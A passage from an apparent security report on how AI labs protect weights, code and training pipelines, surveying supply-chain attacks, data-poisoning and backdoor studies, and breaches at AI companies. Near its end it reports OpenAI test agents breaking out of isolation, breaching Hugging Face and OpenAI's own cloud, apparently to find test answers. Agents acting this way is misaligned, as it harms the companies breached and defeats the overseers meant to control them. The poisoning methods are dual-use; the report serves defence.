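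The scheme also assumes that the intruder cannot take over the checking server, alter the log, or predict which answers the lab will check. Someone who already controls the main servers may also reach the checking server and the log, unless the lab builds them separately. Rinberg and colleagues accept that their method cannot protect weights by itself. It covers only data hidden in answers, and a thief may instead copy the weights from a developer's laptop.

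### Copies on other companies' machines

During training, weights change constantly and stay in a few tightly managed clusters of machines. After release, the lab copies the finished weights to many servers, where they sit in the processors' memory for as long as the service runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that labs rent many of these servers from cloud companies. The lab controls its own software there, but not the building, the cables or the neighbouring machines.

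This gives attackers ways to reach the weights without breaking into the lab's software. They might attack from another customer's machine on the same network or another customer's processor on the same high-speed links, or attach equipment to the server itself. Reading the weights directly from the hardware also bypasses a cap on outgoing data, because the stolen copy never crosses the connection the lab measures.

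Companies keep both user data and model weights on rented servers, but weights are harder to keep encrypted. A company can leave most user data encrypted and decrypt a single record when someone needs it. Weights have to stay readable in memory because the model uses them continually. An attacker who fails to steal them can also try again later, since the file doesn't change.

Confidential computing is the main technical way to protect weights while a model runs. The processor creates a sealed area, called an enclave, that runs only approved software and blocks access by everything else on the machine, including the cloud company's own programs. The processor also encrypts data moving between it and the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. Before sending the weights, the lab can request a signed report from the hardware on what software is running, and withhold the decryption key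 if the report looks wrong.

Jain and colleagues describe several limits. The hardware controls access to the GPU's memory but doesn't encrypt its contents, so someone who probes the chip directly may still be able to read the weights. Any machine that handles the weights but doesn't support the system leaves a gap. The system also slows responses by roughly 10% to 20%, and most models still run without it. Jain and colleagues have some reason to stress these problems, because they are presenting an alternative that scrambles the layout of the weights in memory. They say their method only makes theft more expensive and fails against anyone who controls the server's operating system.

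The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. They would probably have ranked both lower if labs already had them working well.

### Two leaks that needed no break-in

Both leaks of model weights that RAND counted in 2024 came from people who already had a copy of the weights. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files had already spread too widely to remove. The largest version had 65 billion parameters and took up about 130 GB, small enough for many people to download at home within a day.

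In January 2024 an unfamiliar model appeared on Hugging Face, and users noticed that it behaved like one of Mistral's. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. A cap on outgoing data would not have prevented this leak or the LLaMA leak, because Mistral and Meta had both deliberately shared the weights outside the company. Neither company seems to have suffered much. Meta released LLaMA's successor for anyone to download in July 2023, five months after LLaMA came out.

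A developer cannot recall stolen model weights, because a copy of the model runs without contacting the developer. By contrast, Microsoft could cancel its stolen signing key once it understood the attack, and Okta can cancel a stolen token. Leaked user data cannot be recalled either, since nobody can make a leaked conversation private again. Stolen source code is a little easier to deal with, because a company can fix the flaws that a thief finds in it.

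A lab can try to find out which copy of a model leaked. Mensch said that the leaked Mistral model contained a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a copy. Brown and colleagues tested a version that records the time and the server in the weights. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after further training. They consider it the most promising of their defences, but they did not test it against a thief who was trying to remove it. The watermark also would not stop a thief from using the model.

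Much of the pressure to copy model weights comes from inside the lab, because restricted interfaces hinder some research. But if the lab gives many researchers full copies instead, as Meta did with LLaMA, more people could leak them.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also learn from a model without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from one model and trains another to imitate them. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax.

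Limits on outgoing data are almost useless against this. If each answer filled one page, all 16 million would total about 48 GB, or 2.4% of the size of a 2 TB model, and they would look like the service's normal output. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a single account might look like an active customer. A lab has to look for groups of accounts that behave alike, check who its customers are, and perhaps hide the model's written reasoning. These measures resemble a bank's defences against fraud more than the controls that protect source code.

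*US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI warned in September 2026 that AI companies based in China were distilling leading American models. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, so the agencies' warning usefully supports its general claim, but not its exact figures.

It is unclear how much the rivals gained, because the number of exchanges shows how hard they tried but is weak evidence of how much their models improved. Brown and colleagues note that models trained on another model's answers typically perform much worse than the original. But a company that already has a good model may gain a lot by using the answers to fix particular weaknesses.

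Distillation is also hard to classify as a breach. Opening an account under a false name is arguably unauthorised access, but the account holder sees only what any paying customer could see. A lab could therefore keep every intruder out of its systems and still lose part of its lead to distillation.

### Insights that people carry in their heads

Algorithmic insights are the hardest of these assets to contain. A lab can keep weights off laptops, as RAND asks at SL2, but it can't confine an idea to certain devices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Experts at their workshop said that an insight as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

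Some insights are larger, such as a complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but an attacker extracting 10 GB a day could still steal that much code in seconds. Rivals can partly infer other insights by studying how a product behaves. For instance, once a company has released a model that reasons step by step before it answers, rivals know that the approach works.

The study lists 44 attack vectors. Most also apply to weights, but six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, recruiting or questioning former employees, and drawing current ones into revealing conversation. The 20 participating experts repeatedly named human intelligence, meaning spying through people, as their top concern. Even a loyal employee may leak secrets by saying too much in a conference talk. An AI coding assistant with access to all of a lab's code might also show one team's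 methods to someone on another team who isn't allowed to see them.

The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that each person gets only the part they need. It becomes stricter at each security level:

- At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- At the third, the lab formally defines its compartments, keeps a list of who may enter each one, and monitors what passes between them.
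- At the fourth, encryption and the operating system keep the compartments apart, so that even an administrator in one cannot read files in another.
- At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and different compartments buy equipment through separate suppliers.

This limits how much one dishonest or careless employee can give away. It doesn't stop employees from taking material they need for their own work, as Linwei Ding did at Google. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that labs can improve meaningfully at every level, but the higher levels would greatly change daily work. They could involve banning remote work and limiting travel, and would make it harder for researchers to combine ideas from different fields, which is often how they make progress.

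The experts mostly agreed on the drawbacks of strict protection and on the need for it against strong attackers, but they disagreed about when the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. That depends partly on how long an insight stays useful, since rivals may discover some techniques themselves within weeks. A lab that kept its researchers apart to protect such a technique could easily lose more from slower research than from a leak.

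## Can the same practices protect the training pipeline?

Slowing outgoing data makes theft harder, but tampering with a training pipeline requires getting code or data into the lab. A lab takes in large amounts of both every day, including open-source software packages, scraped web pages and data from contractors. An attacker who alters any of these, perhaps by only a few lines, may be able to change how a model behaves or gain access to the lab's systems. A lab can quickly replace a stolen password or remove a bad package, but it may have to retrain a poisoned model from scratch.

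Large technology firms have worked for years to protect code from tampering, and most of their controls also suit a lab's training code. Their practices are much less useful for protecting training data.

### Controls on code

Mandatory code review requires a second engineer to approve each change before it joins the main codebase, which makes it a form of multi-party authorisation. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, gives the example of a contractor at the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap who used legitimate access to add code that redirected money to themselves. A second engineer reviewing that code could have caught the change.

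Review works less well if the attacker is patient enough to become a trusted reviewer. This happened with XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for about two years, until its overworked maintainer shared control of the project. In early 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor that could have given them control of a great many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that logins took half a second too long. Part of the attack was a build script that appeared only in the files offered for download, so people reading the public source code would not have seen it.

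Reviewers also can't see changes made after they finish. In 2020 investigators found that attackers had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, which makes software for managing networks. The attackers, whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, inserted malicious code during each build and left the source code clean. Up to 18,000 customers installed the compromised software.

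Build provenance addresses this stage. It is a record of which source code went into a package, which system built it and with what instructions. SLSA has three build levels:

| Level | Requirement | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build produces a provenance record | Catches mistakes, but an attacker can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted service, not someone's own computer, builds the package and signs the record | An impostor can't produce a valid record for a project they don't control |
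| 3 | The service isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Malicious code in one build can't alter the next or sign a false record |

At SolarWinds, the attackers controlled the build system itself. SLSA says only that its higher levels would have made this harder. A stronger check is to have an independent party rebuild the software from the same source and compare the results. This isn't realistic for a frontier model, because a second training run would cost about as much as the first and probably wouldn't produce identical weights.

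Signatures protect a finished package on its way to the user. The producer signs the file with a private key, and the user's computer checks that nobody has changed it since. A lab can sign a file of model weights in the same way and have each server check the signature before loading it. This stops an attacker who swaps the file in storage. But like a hash, a signature doesn't reveal tampering that happened before the file was signed, which is how SolarWinds came to sign its own infected updates.

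A waiting period, often called a dependency cooldown, blocks new versions of packages until they have been public for a set time. Security companies and other users often spot a malicious version quickly, so a lab that waits can avoid it. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's analysis of ten attacks through packages. Eight of them lasted less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have protected users. It would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, which was public for about five weeks before anyone discovered it.

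Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that waiting depends on other people installing the package first. This is a reasonable objection to a universal waiting rule, although security companies can scan new packages without being victims, but it gives a single lab little reason not to wait. A bigger problem for a lab is that a seven-day wait conflicts with RAND's two-day deadline for critical patches at SL3, so the lab needs an exception for security fixes.

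The last control is to use short-lived credentials in the automated systems that build and publish software. If such a system uses a permanent password, a thief can use it months later. Attackers did something similar at Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools, where they used leaked credentials to replace a file that customers downloaded. A credential that the system issues for a single build soon expires, so it is much less useful to a thief, but malicious code already running inside the build can still use it.

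### OpenAI's warning in March 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI tested several of these controls. In late March 2026, attackers took over the account of a lead maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript package with more than 100 million downloads a week. Security experts attributed the attack to North Korean hackers, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. CPO Magazine reported that malicious versions of the package stayed online for about three hours.

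That was long enough for an automated process at OpenAI to download one and run it. The process signed OpenAI's Mac apps and had access to the certificate that identifies them as genuine. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of the order in which the steps ran, but the company replaced it anyway.

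OpenAI traced the incident to two faults in the configuration of that process. The process referred to a piece of outside code by a label that can be moved to a newer version, instead of naming one exact version. It also had no waiting period for new packages, though even one day would have been enough.

### The TanStack attack

OpenAI then began introducing waiting periods and other protections more widely, but the next attack came about six weeks later. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building web applications. This took six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

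SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how they did it. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and one of TanStack's automated checks ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges. The attackers proposed code that left malicious files in a cache, a store of reusable files, that TanStack's release process also used. When the release process next ran, it loaded those files, which read its short-lived credential from the machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

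TanStack therefore had short-lived credentials and signed provenance, and the attackers got past both. Each malicious package carried a valid provenance record that named the right project and build process. SLSA says the build platform met only its second level, although some reports described the packages as meeting the third. Meeting the third level would have blocked the attack because it forbids one build from planting files in another's cache. SLSA has an interest in defending its own framework, but the rule was already in version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released six months before the attack.

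Both release runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, which was a warning sign because a failed run normally shouldn't publish anything. An alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

The malware was a self-spreading worm that reached more than 170 packages, including some published by Mistral. At OpenAI, it infected two employees' devices. Two days later, OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the attackers had accessed some of the internal source code repositories available to the two employees and stolen a limited set of credentials from those repositories. The company found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or production systems, taken intellectual property, altered its software or used the stolen credentials.

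The affected repositories also contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Someone with these certificates could try to pass off malicious software as OpenAI's. The company isolated the infected devices, replaced the credentials in the affected repositories, temporarily restricted the release of new code and hired an outside firm to investigate. It also began replacing all the certificates, including the macOS one for the second time in about two months.

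OpenAI gave users until 12 June to update before it cancelled the macOS certificate, because cancelling it immediately could have stopped people from installing apps signed with it or opening them for the first time. In the meantime, it arranged for Apple's separate approval system to reject new apps signed with the old certificate, so a Mac would block a fake app unless the user overrode the warning.

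OpenAI had been rolling out its new protections in phases, and the two devices had not yet received them. It says the updated settings would have prevented the download. The most important setting was probably the waiting period. OpenAI was also introducing software to check the provenance of new packages, but the malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance and might well have passed.

### What the incident says about standard practice

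Supporters of standard practice can point out that a simple setting would have stopped both the malware at OpenAI and the Axios malware. OpenAI had partly applied this control, in the terms used for earlier breaches. The worm also doesn't seem to have come close to the model weights, which suggests that an infected device belonging to an ordinary employee need not lead to disaster.

The incident also supports the view that breaches are likely whatever a lab does. OpenAI was already closing the gap, which had just caused another incident, but six weeks was not long enough to protect every device. It had no control over TanStack's build system, and modern software uses so many outside packages that a lab can't inspect all their suppliers. But OpenAI had kept signing certificates where malware on an employee's device could reach them, and companies can keep such keys in a separate, restricted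 system instead.

Nearly everything known about the damage comes from OpenAI, which did not name the firm it hired to investigate. Grafana Labs was another victim of the attack. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* names the investigators and quotes their finding of no evidence of code tampering in the software the company delivers to users. OpenAI's account may be just as accurate, but outsiders have less reason to be sure of it.

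This worm looked for credentials. A more ambitious attacker with the same access might have tried to change a lab's training code, but the change would have had to pass code review. OpenAI did not say whether the affected repositories contained training code, so the incident shows little about how well code review would have stopped such a change.

### Training data that nobody controls

Users can compare a software package with its maintainer's official version, but most web pages in a training set have no official version, and anyone can write a page. Provenance can show which site a page came from and on what day, but not whether the page is poisoned. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) found that existing controls such as encryption and access limits suit many risks to AI data, but not poisoned training data or the backdoors it can create. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour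 in a model that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, poisoning a large model would take an impractical amount of text, because larger models train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. The documents trained a model to write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase.

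One hundred documents were too few, but 250 reliably created the backdoor at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. In that test, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

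The result has important limits. Writing gibberish is easy to teach and does little harm, and frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted in initial training would survive the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, downloading and running a program chosen by the attacker, in models that had also gone through later training. They poisoned the initial training data of three small models, then trained the models on clean data to work as agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the backdoor's trigger, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters,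 ran the attacker's program at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test requests. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was about 10%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

That amount of poison would be about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the agent ran the command on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. So 250 documents may not be enough for every backdoor or every model. But an attacker who can keep trying may accept a low success rate, and the attack worked better on larger models.

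### What data checks can catch

A poisoned page also has to reach the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that text an attacker posts in public comment sections would get that far, using a simulation that posted nothing on real sites. About 3.4% of web pages in the sample had comments, 72% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters that developers use to clean web data. Multiplying these rates gives a probability of about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. That is a lot of work, but automated posting makes it possible.

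The filters remove spam, repetition, text in other languages and poor writing. They aren't designed to detect poison, and pages with ordinary comments passed at a similar rate of 7.2%, so well-written poison has about as good a chance of passing as any other text. In this study, later training removed more of the poison's effect in larger models, leaving about 40% in the smallest and under 15% in one with 709 million parameters. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, but they planted a triggered command, whereas Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another. It is unclear which result better applies to frontier models.

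Other checks do look for poison. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) divides them into those that remove suspicious examples before training, those that reduce their influence during training and those that examine the finished model. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes some of the main methods. One, called spectral signatures, looks for training examples that a model represents unusually. Another tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model, and a third removes parts of the model that stay inactive on clean inputs.

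These methods may miss poisoned data that looks normal. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short, harmless-looking answers that secretly made them favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. None of 11 checks on the data, including spectral signatures, reliably stopped this. Telling an AI judge exactly how the attack worked did not reliably stop it either, nor did having a different model rewrite every answer. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the tampering, but did worse when the behaviour appeared only after a password.

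This attack depended on the share of poisoned examples, and in most of the tests every example was poisoned. That would be very difficult for an outsider to arrange, but not for a company that supplies a whole dataset. A lab can partly protect itself by checking its suppliers and recording who produced each dataset, which is close to standard practice. But the lab still has to trust its suppliers' own security, and attackers have already breached at least one supplier, Mercor.

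Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the lab can then inspect both the data and the model. That advantage depends on inspection working, and the results of Draganov and colleagues suggest that it often may not. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to limit what a finished agent can do, for example by giving it few permissions and asking a person to approve risky commands. Large technology firms already restrict their employees this way. These limits could stop a poisoned agent from running an attacker's program, but they would do little about a model that gives slightly biased advice or adds subtle flaws to the code it writes.

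## How have AI labs themselves been breached?

The worm that reached OpenAI through TanStack in May 2026 was one of several intrusions at AI companies since 2023. The other intruders include a lone hacker, members of an online forum, three security researchers, criminals who resell access to AI models, and AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

### OpenAI's staff forum, 2023

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest technology, and stole details about its design. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times article that revealed the breach. OpenAI told Business Insider that the breach had not affected its source code repositories.

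It is hard to judge how much OpenAI lost, because a forum post explaining why an experiment worked can reveal an algorithmic insight even without any code.

OpenAI said it had "identified and fixed" the underlying problem, but the public accounts don't describe it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the control that should have stopped the hacker was missing, only partly applied, or defeated.

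Executives told employees about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023, and ITPro reported that the board heard about it too. They told neither the public nor the FBI, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public found out 15 months later, from two people who spoke anonymously to the New York Times.

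Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed a technical programme at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him and says the dismissal was unrelated to these concerns. The breach only partly supports his argument. One person was able to reach the forum, but the forum was presumably much less protected than the weights.

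### DeepSeek's open database, January 2025

In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese lab DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open one of its databases without a password. The database contained more than a million log entries, including users' conversations with the chatbot, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A visitor could also have taken control of the database. DeepSeek closed public access soon after Wiz reported the problem.

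Wiz found the database within minutes of examining DeepSeek's public systems, so a hobbyist could have found it too. The researchers did not try to use the keys to get further, so how far they got reflects their restraint more than DeepSeek's defences. It is not publicly known whether someone less restrained had found the database first.

DeepSeek presumably required a login on most of its other systems. If so, it had a security control but did not apply it everywhere, much like Microsoft, which Midnight Blizzard entered through a forgotten test account.

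### Mercor and the Mythos model, spring 2026

Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, supplies AI labs with training data. In 2026 it confirmed that attackers had exposed data it was collecting for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026). The attackers got in through LiteLLM, a compromised open-source package that connects software to AI models, so they didn't have to get past the labs' own logins or device checks.

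In April, Anthropic announced that it would release a new model, Mythos, only to a limited number of companies, because it believed the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum were using it the same day and kept using it regularly. They got in partly through a contractor's access, and information from the Mercor breach reportedly helped them.

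No public report suggests that the group copied the weights. But Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos to keep its abilities away from people who might misuse them, so the restriction still failed at its main purpose. A limit on outgoing data would not have helped, because the group sent the model questions and read its answers.

Anthropic probably applied its restriction only partly. The restriction kept out the general public but not someone who could use a contractor's access. It is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed the group before Bloomberg's source came forward.

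### Hacktron's entry into OpenAI, July 2026

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and used them to reach the company's internal code. The three, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, describe how they did it in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026). The attack took them less than 72 hours from their first discovery.

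The researchers began with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on Discourse. The forum used an image-processing library with a known type of flaw, which let them gain control of the forum by uploading an image. The library's developers had corrected the flaw the year before but had not labelled the change as a security fix. An official notice of the flaw appeared in May 2026, according to KIberblick's *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (2026). Debian, the version of Linux the forum ran on, was still supplying the old library in July.

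People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. The researchers collected the login tokens of people who had done so and found that the tokens also worked on ChatGPT. Some of the tokens belonged to OpenAI employees, who had connected their accounts to other services, including the one that stores OpenAI's code. The researchers then used one employee's copy of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to propose a harmless change to the company's main code repository to prove they could reach it.

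People familiar with that repository told the Wall Street Journal that it contains important algorithmic secrets but no model weights. 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, which summarises the newspaper's report, also gives OpenAI's reply that its review found only "limited" reading of code changes and of information about its private repositories. The researchers stopped when they realised they might see sensitive material. They think they could also have reached some employees' emails and Slack messages, but did not try.

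OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and later paid the researchers $6,500. It added that its bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws, explicitly excludes testing of the forum, and that the payment was only for the flaw in its own login system. Rules like this discourage honest researchers from testing a route that a criminal would use anyway. (Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, puts the events in June, but this conflicts with Hacktron's timeline and the other reports.)

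Two controls failed. Patching was incomplete, because the fix existed but had not reached the forum. OpenAI also had not limited where the public forum's login token worked, so the token could open an employee's account elsewhere. Hardware keys could not have helped, just as they could not have helped against Storm-0558's forged tokens at Microsoft. Code review was still in place, and OpenAI did not accept the proposed change, so the researchers could read internal code more easily than they could alter it.

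People disagree about how much AI contributed to the attack. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a first version, but a standard memory protection on the forum blocked it. Anthropic then released Opus 5, which got past the protection by the next day. Hacktron's technical chief, Mohan Pedhapati, described the team as just three people with subscriptions to Claude and Codex. In *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, Trent (2026) blames basic failures that a competent security programme should have dealt with, and points out that people chose the target and found the weak login.

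Both explanations seem right. Without the old library and the overly powerful token, the researchers would have had nothing to exploit, but those weaknesses might have lasted much longer if exploiting them still took weeks of expert work. The attack's cost matches RAND's second-lowest class of attacker, though the three researchers were more skilled than that class assumes. They also used a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers only to vetted security professionals, but the security company ThreatDown found criminals selling access to similar accounts for as little as $800.

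OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work after this breach and the one involving its own agents. Its president, Brockman, argues in *The Defender’s Window* that AI is making old bugs and forgotten permissions easier to find, and urges other organisations to improve their security at unprecedented speed.

### The two Fireworks breaches, October 2026

Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers but is not a frontier lab. It holds much of what a lab's suppliers hold, including customers' data, keys to customers' other systems and the weights of models customers are still training. Intruders breached its systems twice in October 2026.

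On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. The intruders had read secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that a small number of customers had stored for testing models, according to a Chinese summary of the company's bulletin (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). Fireworks has attributed the breach to a financially motivated criminal group.

The second breach came through a supplier, a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that attackers broke into the provider on 23 October and used it a day later to reach those machines and run their own program. Fireworks noticed the same day, but by then the intruders had reached more customer data. A person familiar with the breach told Bloomberg that it involved tens of thousands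 of files.

Together, the two Fireworks AI breaches exposed billing records and, for a few customers, secrets, parts of datasets and the weights of unfinished models. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, attributes the exposure of the weights to the first breach, but KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) attributes it to the second. The intruders could not take full card numbers because Fireworks does not store them.

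The damage spread to some of its customers:

- Notion, which makes workplace software, lost transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) puts the share of affected workspaces at under 1% and adds that most of the transcripts did not identify the writer.
- Uber lost driver's licence data. The attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to open a cloud environment that Uber had built for it, and Uber's alerts did not go off.
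- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agents' work. The records contained other credentials, which the attacker used to tamper with an extension in Cursor's software marketplace.

The details about Uber and Cursor come from *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which recommends that companies restrict the networks from which a supplier's key will work. A year earlier, a similar restriction on its Salesforce account had protected Okta from the Drift thefts.

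Fireworks had agreed by contract not to keep Notion's data, but Notion found during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some. Fireworks maintains that its main services store nothing by default and that it has no evidence that prompts or answers leaked from them. The two companies may be describing different parts of the service. A customer can't delete a copy it doesn't know its supplier has. Notion didn't learn that its customers' data might be involved until 6 November, almost two weeks after Fireworks had detected the second breach.

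After the breaches, Fireworks removed unnecessary permissions, replaced credentials and separated its systems more strictly. These changes suggest that it had applied least privilege and network separation only partly, though it has not published enough detail to be sure.

The attackers probably wanted access to models rather than their weights. Fireworks links the breaches to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it while the victim pays for the computing. Greig cites Google investigators who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counted nine platforms for AI developers, including Fireworks, that disclosed incidents in October, and added three more in the first days of November.

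### OpenAI's own agents, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never intended to release, could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

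The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also reached production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises these findings from OpenAI's technical report.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruders had altered the public models and datasets on its platform, and the company checked its published software and found it clean. So many developers download models from Hugging Face that tampering there could have affected far more companies than the theft did.

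Early reports also named Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, as a victim. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal's technical chief said that a customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet and that the agents had used it. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later corrected its account of the incident to say that Modal's systems had not been compromised. According to OpenAI, its agents used publicly exposed credentials during the incident to enter four accounts, each on a different outside service. In two of them, the agents only read data.

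The agents also broke into OpenAI. On 19 July they gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure, three days after Hugging Face published its first account of the attack and two days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

Several controls failed at OpenAI:

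- **Isolation.** The test environment had no direct internet access, but its isolation depended partly on another company's software, which had a flaw that nobody knew about. The agents found and used this zero-day, so they defeated the control.
- **Patching.** A machine underneath the test environment had a recently disclosed flaw that OpenAI had not yet fixed. OpenAI had therefore applied this control only partly.
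- **Credentials.** Agents that controlled one machine could go on to collect credentials for several internal systems. In a separate test the same day, another model found signing-key material left over from earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential. Strict least privilege and prompt deletion of old keys would have limited both.
- **Monitoring.** A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the test did not need to stop. A month before that, an internal team had noticed agents going online without permission. The monitoring worked at least twice, and the failure was in the response.

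OpenAI acknowledged that some of these early signs could have led it to respond sooner. Google had a similar monitoring failure with Linwei Ding, when an investigator found some of the suspicious uploads and closed the case.

Hugging Face did better at detection. Its software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion by connecting several of them. When the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours. It said this work would usually take days.

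### When the insider is software

Agents are becoming insiders at AI labs in the ordinary sense, because labs give them access to code and computing power to do an employee's work. The July incident shows some ways they differ from the insiders that standard security practices were designed for.

Human insiders usually have access but no unusual hacking skill. Ding, for example, got past Google's monitoring with a notes app. OpenAI's agents had some access and could also find zero-day vulnerabilities. A control that works against a disgruntled engineer may therefore fail against an agent with the same permissions.

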